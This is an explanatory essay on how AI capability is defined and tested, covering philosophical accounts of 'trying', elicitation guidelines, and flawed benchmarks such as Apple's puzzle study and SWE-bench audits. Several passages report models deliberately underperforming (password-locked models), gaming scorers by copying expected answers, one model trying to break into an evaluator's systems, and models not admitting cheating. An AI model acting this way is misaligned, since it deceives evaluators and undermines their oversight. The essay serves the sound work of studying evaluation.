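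Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have any recognisable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. They conclude that a goal can be realised in too many ways to leave a distinctive trace. This is only weak evidence against probes of a single large model as it runs, but it suggests that a probe for trying in one model may not work in another.

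### The interpretive view and the view that nothing answers to "trying"

Some philosophers would say that this is the wrong place to look. Daniel Dennett held that we are entitled to attribute goals to a system when doing so lets us predict its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a formal version by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting the cheese to the extent that attributing that goal to it predicts its turns. On this interpretive view, a model is trying to add if treating it as an adder predicts its answers better than the alternatives, and there is nothing further to find out.

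The view explains why we are so sure that a model which drops carries is adding, and we can apply it to any system without settling what goes on inside. It also handles the useless key, since either description will do if both predict the moves equally well. But Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects the fit between a system and our way of modelling it, not an objective property of the system. They ask whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, a language model may be trying to give the right answer or the answer that a user would approve of, and most tests won't distinguish the two.

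For the conditional analysis, the main trouble with the interpretive view is that predictions depend on capabilities as well as goals. If we assume a weak model is trying to add and so expect perfect sums, we will predict its answers badly. We need some idea of how well the model adds to judge whether it is trying, but under the conditional analysis we need to know whether it is trying to judge how well it adds. An interpreter can estimate both at once from many runs, much as we work out a stranger's beliefs and wishes together from what she does. But more than one pair of estimates may fit the same runs. Model A always tried and made mistakes, while model C often didn't try, yet their success rates matched at every length of sum.

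The opposite view is that no part of a language model, and no pattern in its behaviour, counts as trying. According to the causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls possibly the most widely accepted, intentional action requires mental states such as desires, beliefs or intentions that cause the behaviour in the right way. Someone who thinks that language models have no such states will conclude that they never try. The fact that we haven't found an event of trying in people either would not refute this. If Ludwig is right, there is no such event, but people still have intentions, which his formula requires.

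Suppose this view is correct and it is impossible for a language model to try anything. In Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true whatever comes after it. "If the model tried to prove the theorem, it would succeed" would then be true of every model and every theorem, and the conditional analysis would credit UNIFORM with every ability. So those who deny that models try should give up the analysis for models and describe what models can do by their success rates under permitted prompts.

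The dispute over whether models try makes little difference for a model that sometimes refuses sums and otherwise adds as well as it can. An evaluator on either side can leave out the refusals and call the rest "attempts" or just "numbers". The two views differ more over a password-locked model. An interpreter who knows about the password can say that the model tries only when it receives it, because that hypothesis predicts its answers with and without the password. Someone who thinks that models never try can still report both success rates, which is all she needs to decide whether to release the model. But she cannot describe the wrong answers as anything other than failures.

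## Capability read as success under instruction

Evaluators can avoid the question of what trying is by instructing a model to do something and seeing whether it does. This practice suggests the instruction reading, on which a model can do X if and only if it would do X if instructed to. This is the conditional analysis with "was instructed" in place of "tried". Few people state it outright, but Voudouris and colleagues come close with their account of mathematical capability, which depends on how a system would answer if asked.

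The substitution has advantages. An instruction is text that the evaluator writes, so she can make the "if" clause true whenever she likes and show anybody that she did. She can send the same instruction a thousand times, and she doesn't need a view on whether models have intentions. She also avoids the puzzle of Lehrer's phobia, because she can find out what a model would do if instructed by instructing it. If it refuses every time, the instruction reading implies that it cannot do the task.

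But the evaluator no longer knows whether the model made an attempt. Under the conditional analysis, ability depends on *c*, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Under the instruction reading, it depends on the success rate *a* × *c*, where *a* is how often the model makes an attempt when told to. The two are equal only if the model attempts everything it is told to do.

The condition "if instructed" also leaves many details unspecified. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to specify the version of the system they tested, its settings and tools, and any limit on tokens or queries. Without such details, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration. The same paper reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that performance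 on certain agentic tasks differed much more between ways of eliciting capabilities than between versions of a model.

### What evaluators add to the instruction

Evaluators therefore usually widen the reading by asking what the model would do if given a good prompt, useful tools, enough time and perhaps a little further training.

OpenAI gave an early version of this reading in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a model for writing programs. The paper calls a model capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. One sufficient condition is that someone can make the model perform the task by prompting it, by training it on far less data than it was originally trained on, or by "model surgery".

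Chen and colleagues' definition allowed them to say that Codex sometimes wrote worse programs than it could. They put three solved problems before each new one, and in some prompts the solutions contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote buggier programs after the buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little, so Codex still did worse than it was able to. They suggested that Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the text in the style of its training data than to help the user. They considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model, but thought this unlikely to matter much because its training data contained plenty of bad code.

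Their definition is circular, however. It counts techniques that harness a latent capability and excludes those that add a new one, so we can't apply it without knowing what the model could already do. They also offered a second sufficient condition, that the model can do some other task Y that requires doing X. This would let an evaluator credit a model with an ability it never displays, but she will rarely know that Y requires X. For example, someone who can't add up the prices in two shopping baskets may still be able to tell which is cheaper by noticing that every item in one costs less than its counterpart in the other.

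Evaluation bodies can avoid the circle by asking what people could get out of a model with reasonable effort, whether or not the capability was there before. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) aims to measure what is "accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". It asks for at least some training in following instructions and using tools, and for software that lets the model reason step by step and run commands. It gives three reasons for not testing the model as it is. Attackers may modify a stolen model, users of a popular one will try many approaches, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the tests. If a model is its weights, as Harding and Sharadin propose, then METR is partly measuring other models that someone could make from this one, which suits its purpose because a thief with the weights could make them too.

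Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, wants to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities". The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities, although unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. It lists techniques such as choosing the best of many responses and having several copies of a model criticise each other. It also cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

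The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and that match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the way the model will be used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Examples of these methods include prompting, tools, extra computing and further training. The European Commission says that providers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk.

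The Institute also compared developers' reports and notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic allowed flexible token limits in cyber tests and reported "pass@5" results in some tests concerning weapons of mass destruction. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds, so a model that succeeds in 20 per cent of runs passes about 67 per cent of the time.

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds in terms of what a model can do, so they depend on such tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Conclusions like this, that a model cannot do something, are the hardest to support with a test.

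### Where the instruction reading goes wrong

An evaluator who relies on the bare instruction reading can misjudge a model's ability, because a model may fail at a task it is able to do or succeed at one it is not able to do.

| Mistake | Cause | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, but fails | Refusal | The model writes good sales emails but declines to write a fraudulent one | Testing a version without refusal training |
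| Able, but fails | Misunderstanding | Asked for item 1 of a list, it counts from 0, as programmers often do, and gives the second item | Rewording the request |
| Able, but fails | Deliberate underperformance | It gives wrong answers on purpose | Training it on a few right answers |
| Able, but fails | Output limit | It has 4,000 tokens in which to list the 9,592 prime numbers below 100,000 | Raising the limit or asking for a shorter list |
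| Succeeds, but unable | Memorised answer | It recites a published proof but cannot prove a slightly different theorem | Altering the problem |
| Succeeds, but unable | Answer in the prompt | One of the worked examples is the test question itself | Removing the example |
| Succeeds, but unable | Luck | It picks the right option out of four | Asking again with the options shuffled |
| Succeeds, but unable | Gaming the scorer | It finds the file with the expected answer and copies it | Reading the record of its actions |

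A model that would never attempt a task whatever the prompt is arguably unable to do it, so its refusals don't belong in the table. For ordinary refusals, METR's guidelines offer several remedies. The evaluator can remove the cause and rerun the test, get the model past the refusal and let it continue, or count the run as a success. Counting refusals as successes can greatly overstate the model's ability. Suppose that in 100 runs a model refuses 40 times, succeeds 30 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 30 per cent overall and 50 per cent among the runs it attempted, but counting refusals as successes gives 70 per cent. That would be right only if the model would have succeeded every time it refused, which seems unlikely given that it failed half the runs it attempted.

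### "Success proves capability, failure proves nothing"

A common response to the first four rows is that success proves a capability while failure proves nothing, but each half of this slogan is true only under certain conditions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes a claim similar to the slogan when it calls a provider's capability evaluation a "lower bound, not an upper bound", and it recommends that providers disclose how they elicited the result. *The Elicitation Game* gives some support for this caution, noting numerous cases in which people have brought out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release.

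The last four rows are all exceptions to the first half. Gaming the scorer is common enough to matter in practice. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests attempted it in some runs. In these tests, models have to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, without breaking the rules of the task. In one task that the Institute had mistakenly made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's testing systems. If it had found the flag there, it would have passed a test that no amount of skill at the intended task could pass. Asking models about their conduct didn't reliably reveal the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended so heavily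 on how METR counted cheating that it considered none of its estimates robust.

A successful cheat still shows some ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which takes some skill, though not the skill the task was meant to test. Similarly, a model that recites a memorised proof can produce that proof. The recitation is a counterexample only if we conclude from it that the model can prove theorems of that kind. Some answers, such as a recipe for a poison, are dangerous whether the model worked them out or remembered them.

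A lucky success is stronger evidence of an ability when a system without that ability would succeed less often. Chen and colleagues report that Codex solved three sample problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on a single run. It would be odd to say without qualification that Codex could solve the third. But its 0.5 per cent success rate on that problem is better evidence of programming ability than a score of 25 per cent on a four-option chemistry exam is of chemistry knowledge, because UNIFORM would get a quarter of the exam right and almost never write a working program.

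The second half of the slogan conflicts with the first. Success is evidence of ability only if able models succeed more often than unable ones. But then able models also fail less often, so failure must be some evidence of inability. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a task. If it can, it will succeed with a given prompting strategy 80 per cent of the time, and if it cannot, it will always fail. After one failure, the probability that it can do the task is

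$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.17$$

If the evaluator tries three strategies whose results are independent, three failures reduce it to about 0.8 per cent.

Failures are often not independent, though. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some fault, such as test software that cuts answers short, would make even an able model fail with every strategy. After three failures, the probability that the model is able is 5.4 per cent, and no number of further failures can bring it below 4.8. To learn more, the evaluator has to look for the fault. A refusal is no evidence either way if able and unable models would refuse the request equally often.

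### What would justify "cannot"

An evaluator can say that a model cannot do a task when a model that could do it would be unlikely to fail all her tests. She has to try different kinds of tests as well as many of them, because the causes of misleading failure need different remedies. Rewording the prompt fifty times, for example, won't help a model that runs out of tokens. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, as well as the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's guide to setting up the software that runs it as an agent.

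She also has to look at how the model fails. METR's guidelines call a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying capability and an easy fix would work across nearly all tasks, as when an agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. In between are "tradeoffs", where correcting the problem on one task may cause trouble on others. For example, telling an agent to hurry might help when it runs out of tokens from checking every step, but might lead to careless mistakes elsewhere.

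One clue is whether the errors all go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, which a line in the prompt may correct. One that overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others probably can't judge it well. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

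A failure is more informative when it is a near miss. If a model multiplies two ten-digit numbers and gets every digit right except a few in the middle, then refusal, misunderstanding and output limits are poor explanations of the failure. But a near miss also suggests that a little help, such as a calculator or a reminder to check, might be enough for the model to succeed. It is therefore stronger evidence that the model cannot do the task unaided than that nobody could get the model to do it.

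Results on easier versions of a task help to distinguish inability from a faulty test. METR expects success rates close to 1 on the easiest tasks, falling towards 0 on the hardest. If a model solves 99, 95, 60 and 3 per cent of problems with two, four, eight and sixteen steps respectively, this is good evidence that it cannot reliably solve sixteen-step problems, unless it attempts fewer of the longer ones. If it scores 4, 2, 5 and 3 per cent instead, the evaluator should first suspect the set-up. Success on very hard tasks may be a sign of lucky guessing, as may wildly uneven scores on a single task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

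The evaluator should also describe the inability no more broadly than the failures warrant. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* requires consistent failure across similar items before it diagnoses a weakness. Its example is a model that can find a fact in a passage but fails to combine evidence from several paragraphs. Calling this model weak at reading comprehension would be misleading, because its weakness is in combining evidence over long texts.

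An evaluator can estimate how often her whole procedure misses an ability by trying it on models that she knows have one. METR suggests using a password-locked model, though it does not firmly require one, and checking that the lock does not affect the final score. If the procedure uncovered the hidden ability in 19 of 20 such models, the estimated miss rate would be 1 in 20, which she could use in a calculation like the one above. This estimate would be rough, since an ordinary model may fail for reasons that the locked models don't share.

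Testing cannot rule out every method of elicitation. METR asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and it accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that yields large gains within a week. A careful evaluator who says a model "cannot" do a task therefore states which methods and how much effort the claim covers. If she tried only prompts and tools, her failures may justify saying that people who can only send the model prompts won't get it to do the task, but they are much weaker evidence about people who have the weights.

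## Misunderstood instructions and faulty tasks

Before concluding that a model cannot do something, an evaluator also has to be sure that the model was working on the task she intended and that the task was sound. Suppose she wants the model to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. The right answer is 100, but the model gives 89. It may have ignored the words "in base 9" and added in base 10. If she forgot to write those words, 89 is the right answer to the question she asked. And if her answer sheet contains a mistake, she may mark a model wrong for answering 100. The model did not try and fail to add in base 9 in any of these cases.

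### Checking that the model understood

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, designed checks for the first kind of mistake. They wanted to know whether language models at the time had general skills or only procedures that worked on familiar tasks, so they took 11 tasks and changed the usual rules of each. For example, models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, work with an invented version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. Wu and colleagues call these tasks "counterfactual", meaning only that an unusual rule applies.

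For each changed rule, they added a much easier question whose answer depends on that rule. To check that a model was using base 9, they asked for the integer after a given one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, but a model still counting in base 10 will answer 19.

OpenAI's GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did consistently worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. Three other models also did worse, though they passed the checks less reliably. Most scores on the changed tasks were still better than chance, but some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

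The model usually got the easy question separately from the main one. A model that passed can therefore apply the rule when asked about it, but it may still have slipped back into base 10 for the sum. Wrong answers can reveal this slip, as an answer of 89 does, because base 9 has no digit 9.

The drawing task avoids this problem because the check and the task were part of the same output. Wu and colleagues asked for code that would draw an object upside down and, as a check, a straight line that would normally be at the top. In some of the examples they show, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left a house or a penguin upright. It had evidently understood the instruction in the same run in which it failed to follow it, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the failure. However, a changed task may be harder. Wu and colleagues mention that someone who recalls a tune in its usual key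 and then transposes it has to do two things instead of one.

More recent work tests an ability separately from the other things a model has to get right first. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that can process images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller questions, some of which depend on others. For example, a model that puts views of a scene in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where the camera was. They asked each question without help, then with the right answers to the questions it depended on, and then with wrong answers.

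On the tasks classed as cognitive, the models averaged 0.41 without help and 0.72 when given the right answers, which removed 54 per cent of the error. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72 to 75 per cent of the error remained, so most of those failures seem to come from a lack of the ability being tested. But wrong answers also improved the cognitive scores of ten of the twelve models. Since a wrong answer doesn't supply the missing fact, it probably helped by showing the model which steps to take. Some of the improvement from the right answers may therefore have come from explaining the task.

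### Instructions with something missing

People often leave out part of what they want and add it later. To simulate this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had another language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six tasks, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times in each format on 15 models, collecting over 200,000 conversations.

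In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user has not yet mentioned the melting, a model that answers three hours has done the arithmetic correctly but answered too early. Laban and Hayashi found that models often do this and then rely too much on their earlier answers.

On average, models performed 39 per cent worse when they received an instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. To see why, Laban and Hayashi compared good and bad runs of the same instruction. Scores on good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112 per cent. So the models mostly became less consistent, and many could still solve the problems on a good run.

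They also tried several ways of presenting the same information to two of OpenAI's models. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
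| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

By the end of these conversations the model has all the information it needs, so missing information can't fully explain a wrong final answer. Repeating all of it in a last message recovered only about half of GPT-4o's lost performance. The rest must come from the conversation itself, including the answers the model had already given. Such a failure is evidence that the model is bad at changing its mind, but not that it can't do the sum, which it may well get right when given the whole problem in one message.

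The list format gives the model the same information in different words, so it also shows how much wording matters. Across all 15 models, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance with the list. Three of the weaker models kept only 86 to 92 per cent, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 lost nothing on average. The effect on a single task can be much larger than the average effect. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B kept 93 per cent overall, but its programming score fell from 72.0 to 52.7.

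### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a group at Apple set off a public argument about whether a failure came from the models or from the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, four puzzles that can be made bigger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. To free the largest disk she has to move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards she has to move them back on top of it. If $M(N)$ is the smallest number of moves for *N* disks, then

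$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Eight disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767.

Each model had 25 tries at each size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write shorter chains of thought. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities, and newspapers reported the finding widely. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* accused the researchers of overlooking mundane explanations.

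*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it, and the technology news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. But anyone can check its two main objections.

One fault in the Tower of Hanoi task is the length of its solutions. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, so the solution for 15 disks needs about 330,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 could write at most 64,000, which is too few even for 13 disks, which need about 82,000. Lawsen calculated that a limit of 100,000 would allow 13 disks but no more. Beyond 13 disks, a model with either limit would fail however well it understood the puzzle.

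The other objection concerns a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and scored them as failures, so a model that correctly replied "this is impossible" would have scored zero.

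Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, but they defended the rest. The models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had conceded that the failures came well before the limit, and suggested that models stop early to save space. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move.

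Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy but said he had run too few trials for firm statistics. The program is in many textbooks, so a model could have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a student who uses software in a calculus exam has not shown that she understands integration. The two sides were partly talking about different abilities, since a model may be able to write a program that produces all 32,767 moves but be unable to write out 255 of them without a mistake.

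### What the follow-up tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed both faults and tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per puzzle. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, which kept each answer short. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

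The same model reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. That takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but every crossing is equally simple. With five pairs and three seats, the solver has to search for one of very few solutions. The number of moves is thus a poor guide to difficulty, as Lawsen had said. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the growth of the solution as only one of three properties that limit what such models can learn, along with the number of possible moves and how local their effects are.

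So the finding that these models failed at eight disks still holds, and output limits do not explain the failure. It is much less clear what the failure implies about reasoning. If a model made each move correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would finish a five-disk puzzle 73 per cent of the time and an eight-disk puzzle only 8 per cent of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, where it failed at eight disks, one disk sooner than with sampling. This shows that random sampling did not cause the failure, but a model can make occasional mistakes at temperature zero too.

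Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would not produce that difference, so occasional slips are not the whole explanation either. The models also did no better when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. These models, all now more than a year old, seem to have been unable to carry out a long procedure reliably. This doesn't show that they could not reason, since a person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly may also lose her place before move 255.

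The river-crossing result held up less well. After the revision, Shojaee and colleagues relied on their models' mostly failing with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size, so the failure, though real, reflected the models they had chosen.

### Audits of coding and mathematics tests

Apple's puzzles have simple rules, so people found their faults within days. Faults in more realistic tests can go unnoticed for much longer. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a problem from a real software project and runs tests on the code it writes. It had been widely used since August 2024 by the time OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning it.

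OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks required particular function names that the instructions didn't mention, so a programmer who fixed the fault but used another name would fail. Another 18.8 per cent tested for unrelated features. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, were faulty, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not audit.

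A model can still pass a test like this if it has seen the original solution. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen such solutions, since they could reproduce the original fixes. Faulty tests therefore lower scores and also favour a model that has memorised the solution over one that can program but hasn't seen the name the test expects.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But OpenAI judged about 30 per cent of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that share holds for the public tasks, about 512 of them are sound, so a model that passed 587 (80.3 per cent) must have passed at least about 75 broken ones.

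Some of those successes may be legitimate, because a broken task can still be solvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, and a model may guess correctly what a vague request means. It also reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

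Even mathematics problems with a single right answer can be faulty. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, revised its FrontierMath problems in June 2026, it dealt with errors in 42 per cent of them.

### Finding the fault before blaming the model

An evaluator can check for a misunderstanding by asking the model to restate the task before doing it. If the model writes "I will add these numbers in base 10", she has found the problem. The request may change what the model does, because the restatement becomes part of the text it continues. She could ask for the restatement in a separate run, but then she learns less about the run that failed. Even a correct restatement doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it, as the upright penguin shows.

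Rewording the instruction helps when the wording was the problem, as with the model that counts the items of a list from 0. But it doesn't help if every version omits the same fact. For example, every paraphrase of Jay's problem that leaves out the melting leads to the answer "three hours".

A worked example can supply a fact missing from the instructions, even if the evaluator hasn't noticed the gap. One example of a base-9 sum shows the model which base to use, and one example of an answer shows the format that the marking program accepts. But examples may also teach the skill or give away the answers, so the evaluator should test on different problems and report the results with and without the examples. Examples can also make results worse. GPT-4 added less accurately in bases 11 and 16 with one example than with none, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because those bases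 use letters as digits.

Rewording a task or adding examples won't reveal that it has no solution, so somebody has to try to solve it first. Apple's puzzle, with six pairs of people and a boat, has only $2^{13}$, or 8,192, arrangements, because each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank. A short program could have searched them all in a moment and shown that the puzzle was impossible.

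The person who solves the task by hand should not be the one who wrote it, and should work from the same instructions as the model. Whoever wrote a programming task knows what the function should be called and may not notice that the instructions leave out the name. Her solution also passes the tests because she wrote them to fit it. A second programmer who solves the problem differently is much more likely to find that the tests reject correct work. Checking hundreds of tasks this way takes a long time, so an evaluator might begin with those that every model fails and those that only one model passes.

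### Whether understanding the instruction is part of the ability

One could object that these remedies excuse too much. People who use a language model depend on it to understand what they write. A waiter who carries plates beautifully but brings people the wrong dishes isn't able to wait at tables, even if he would have brought the right ones had he understood the orders. Similarly, a model that answers "three hours" before it knows about the melting snowballs has a real fault as an assistant, because finding out what the user wants is part of the job.

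If understanding the instruction were part of every ability, one weakness would look like hundreds. A mathematician who reads only Finnish will fail an algebra exam set in English, along with exams in history and chemistry. It would be absurd to conclude that she can't do algebra, and anyone who did would teach her algebra when she needs to learn English. On the instruction reading, a model can do whatever it would do if instructed. If the instruction is always in English, this reading has the same consequence for a model that doesn't understand English.

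The conditional analysis gives a better answer, which is that the exam doesn't test her algebra, because she doesn't know she has been asked to solve the equations and so never tries. A model that adds in base 10 has likewise attempted a different sum, and its failure is little evidence of what would happen if it attempted the right one. The waiter's task, by contrast, is to bring people what they ordered, so understanding the order is part of doing it well. Whether a misunderstanding counts against an ability depends on whether the description of the act includes responding to someone's words.

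The case is harder when the model lacks the concept and not just the word. The medieval knight who has never heard of an iPhone can't look for one, and a model that has no idea what base 9 is can't try to add in it. If the model adds correctly once someone explains that each column carries over at nine, it arguably could do so all along, because the explanation is too short to teach addition to a child who can't add in base 10. But if the model needs 16 worked examples and still makes mistakes, it is hard to defend calling them a clarification of the instruction.

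## The conditional analysis of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin count only a model's attempts at the task when they define a capability, so they exclude misunderstandings such as the sum done in base 10. They call their proposal the conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA. They think the central idea of the original analysis can help evaluators sort a model's outputs, but they accept that Austin's and Lehrer's examples are real problems for that analysis, and they don't claim that a conditional can explain every use of "can".

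### What an account of capabilities has to get right

Harding and Sharadin start from a deliberately crude evaluation. An evaluator picks one query, puts it into one prompt and runs the model once. She concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

A single success might be luck, as it would be for UNIFORM, the program that draws every token at random. An account of capabilities should therefore treat reliable success as stronger evidence, which requires testing many queries. Harding and Sharadin don't say how reliable the success must be. They note that a developer may worry if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all.

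A failure can also mislead, as when Kevin makes mistakes about Ming vases in a poorly lit room. So an account must also let the ability stay the same while the results vary with how we elicit it. One definition that meets both requirements is that a model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably does X across queries. Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners have something like this in mind.

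They reject it because a model can reliably give right answers by doing something other than the task being tested. Kevin might have memorised which vases in the test are forgeries. Or he might be picking out the worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries. He would get a high score either way, but would do badly with new vases or with a well-kept forgery. An account of ability should explain why coincidental successes like these are no evidence of the ability, and give evaluators a way to spot them.

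The problem also arises with real models. Google's early language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that a few simple rules could largely explain its scores, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. By that rule, "The pilot thanked the nurse" follows from "The nurse thanked the pilot". BERT did worse on examples written so that the rules gave the wrong answer.

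Harding and Sharadin's simplest examples are two prompts that both ask for 23 + 34. One first tells the model to output 57 whatever the user asks. The other tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to output 57. Both answers are correct, but neither shows that the model can add. The first prompt is a particular problem for the practitioners' definition, because writing the right answer into every prompt would give a perfect score to a model that could only copy.

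### The test on 23 + 34

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the practitioners' definition. On CAMA, a model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model does X. The "if" clause replaces "if S tried". Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because an output can be directed at adding and still give the wrong sum.

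A good explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different. If the model answered 57 because it added 23 and 34, it should answer 58 when the first number is 24, and still answer 57 when the question is written with "plus" instead of the symbol. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test. An output is directed at the task if it changes when the evaluator changes what the query asks and stays the same when she changes only its wording. She should make only changes that the model could encounter in use. If all its users write in English, she should not translate the question into Finnish.

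The table applies the test to five things a model might be doing.

| What the model is doing | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 | Attempt at adding, by the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding correctly | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Adding, but always getting one too many | 58 | 59 | 58 | Yes |
| Following the instruction to output 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
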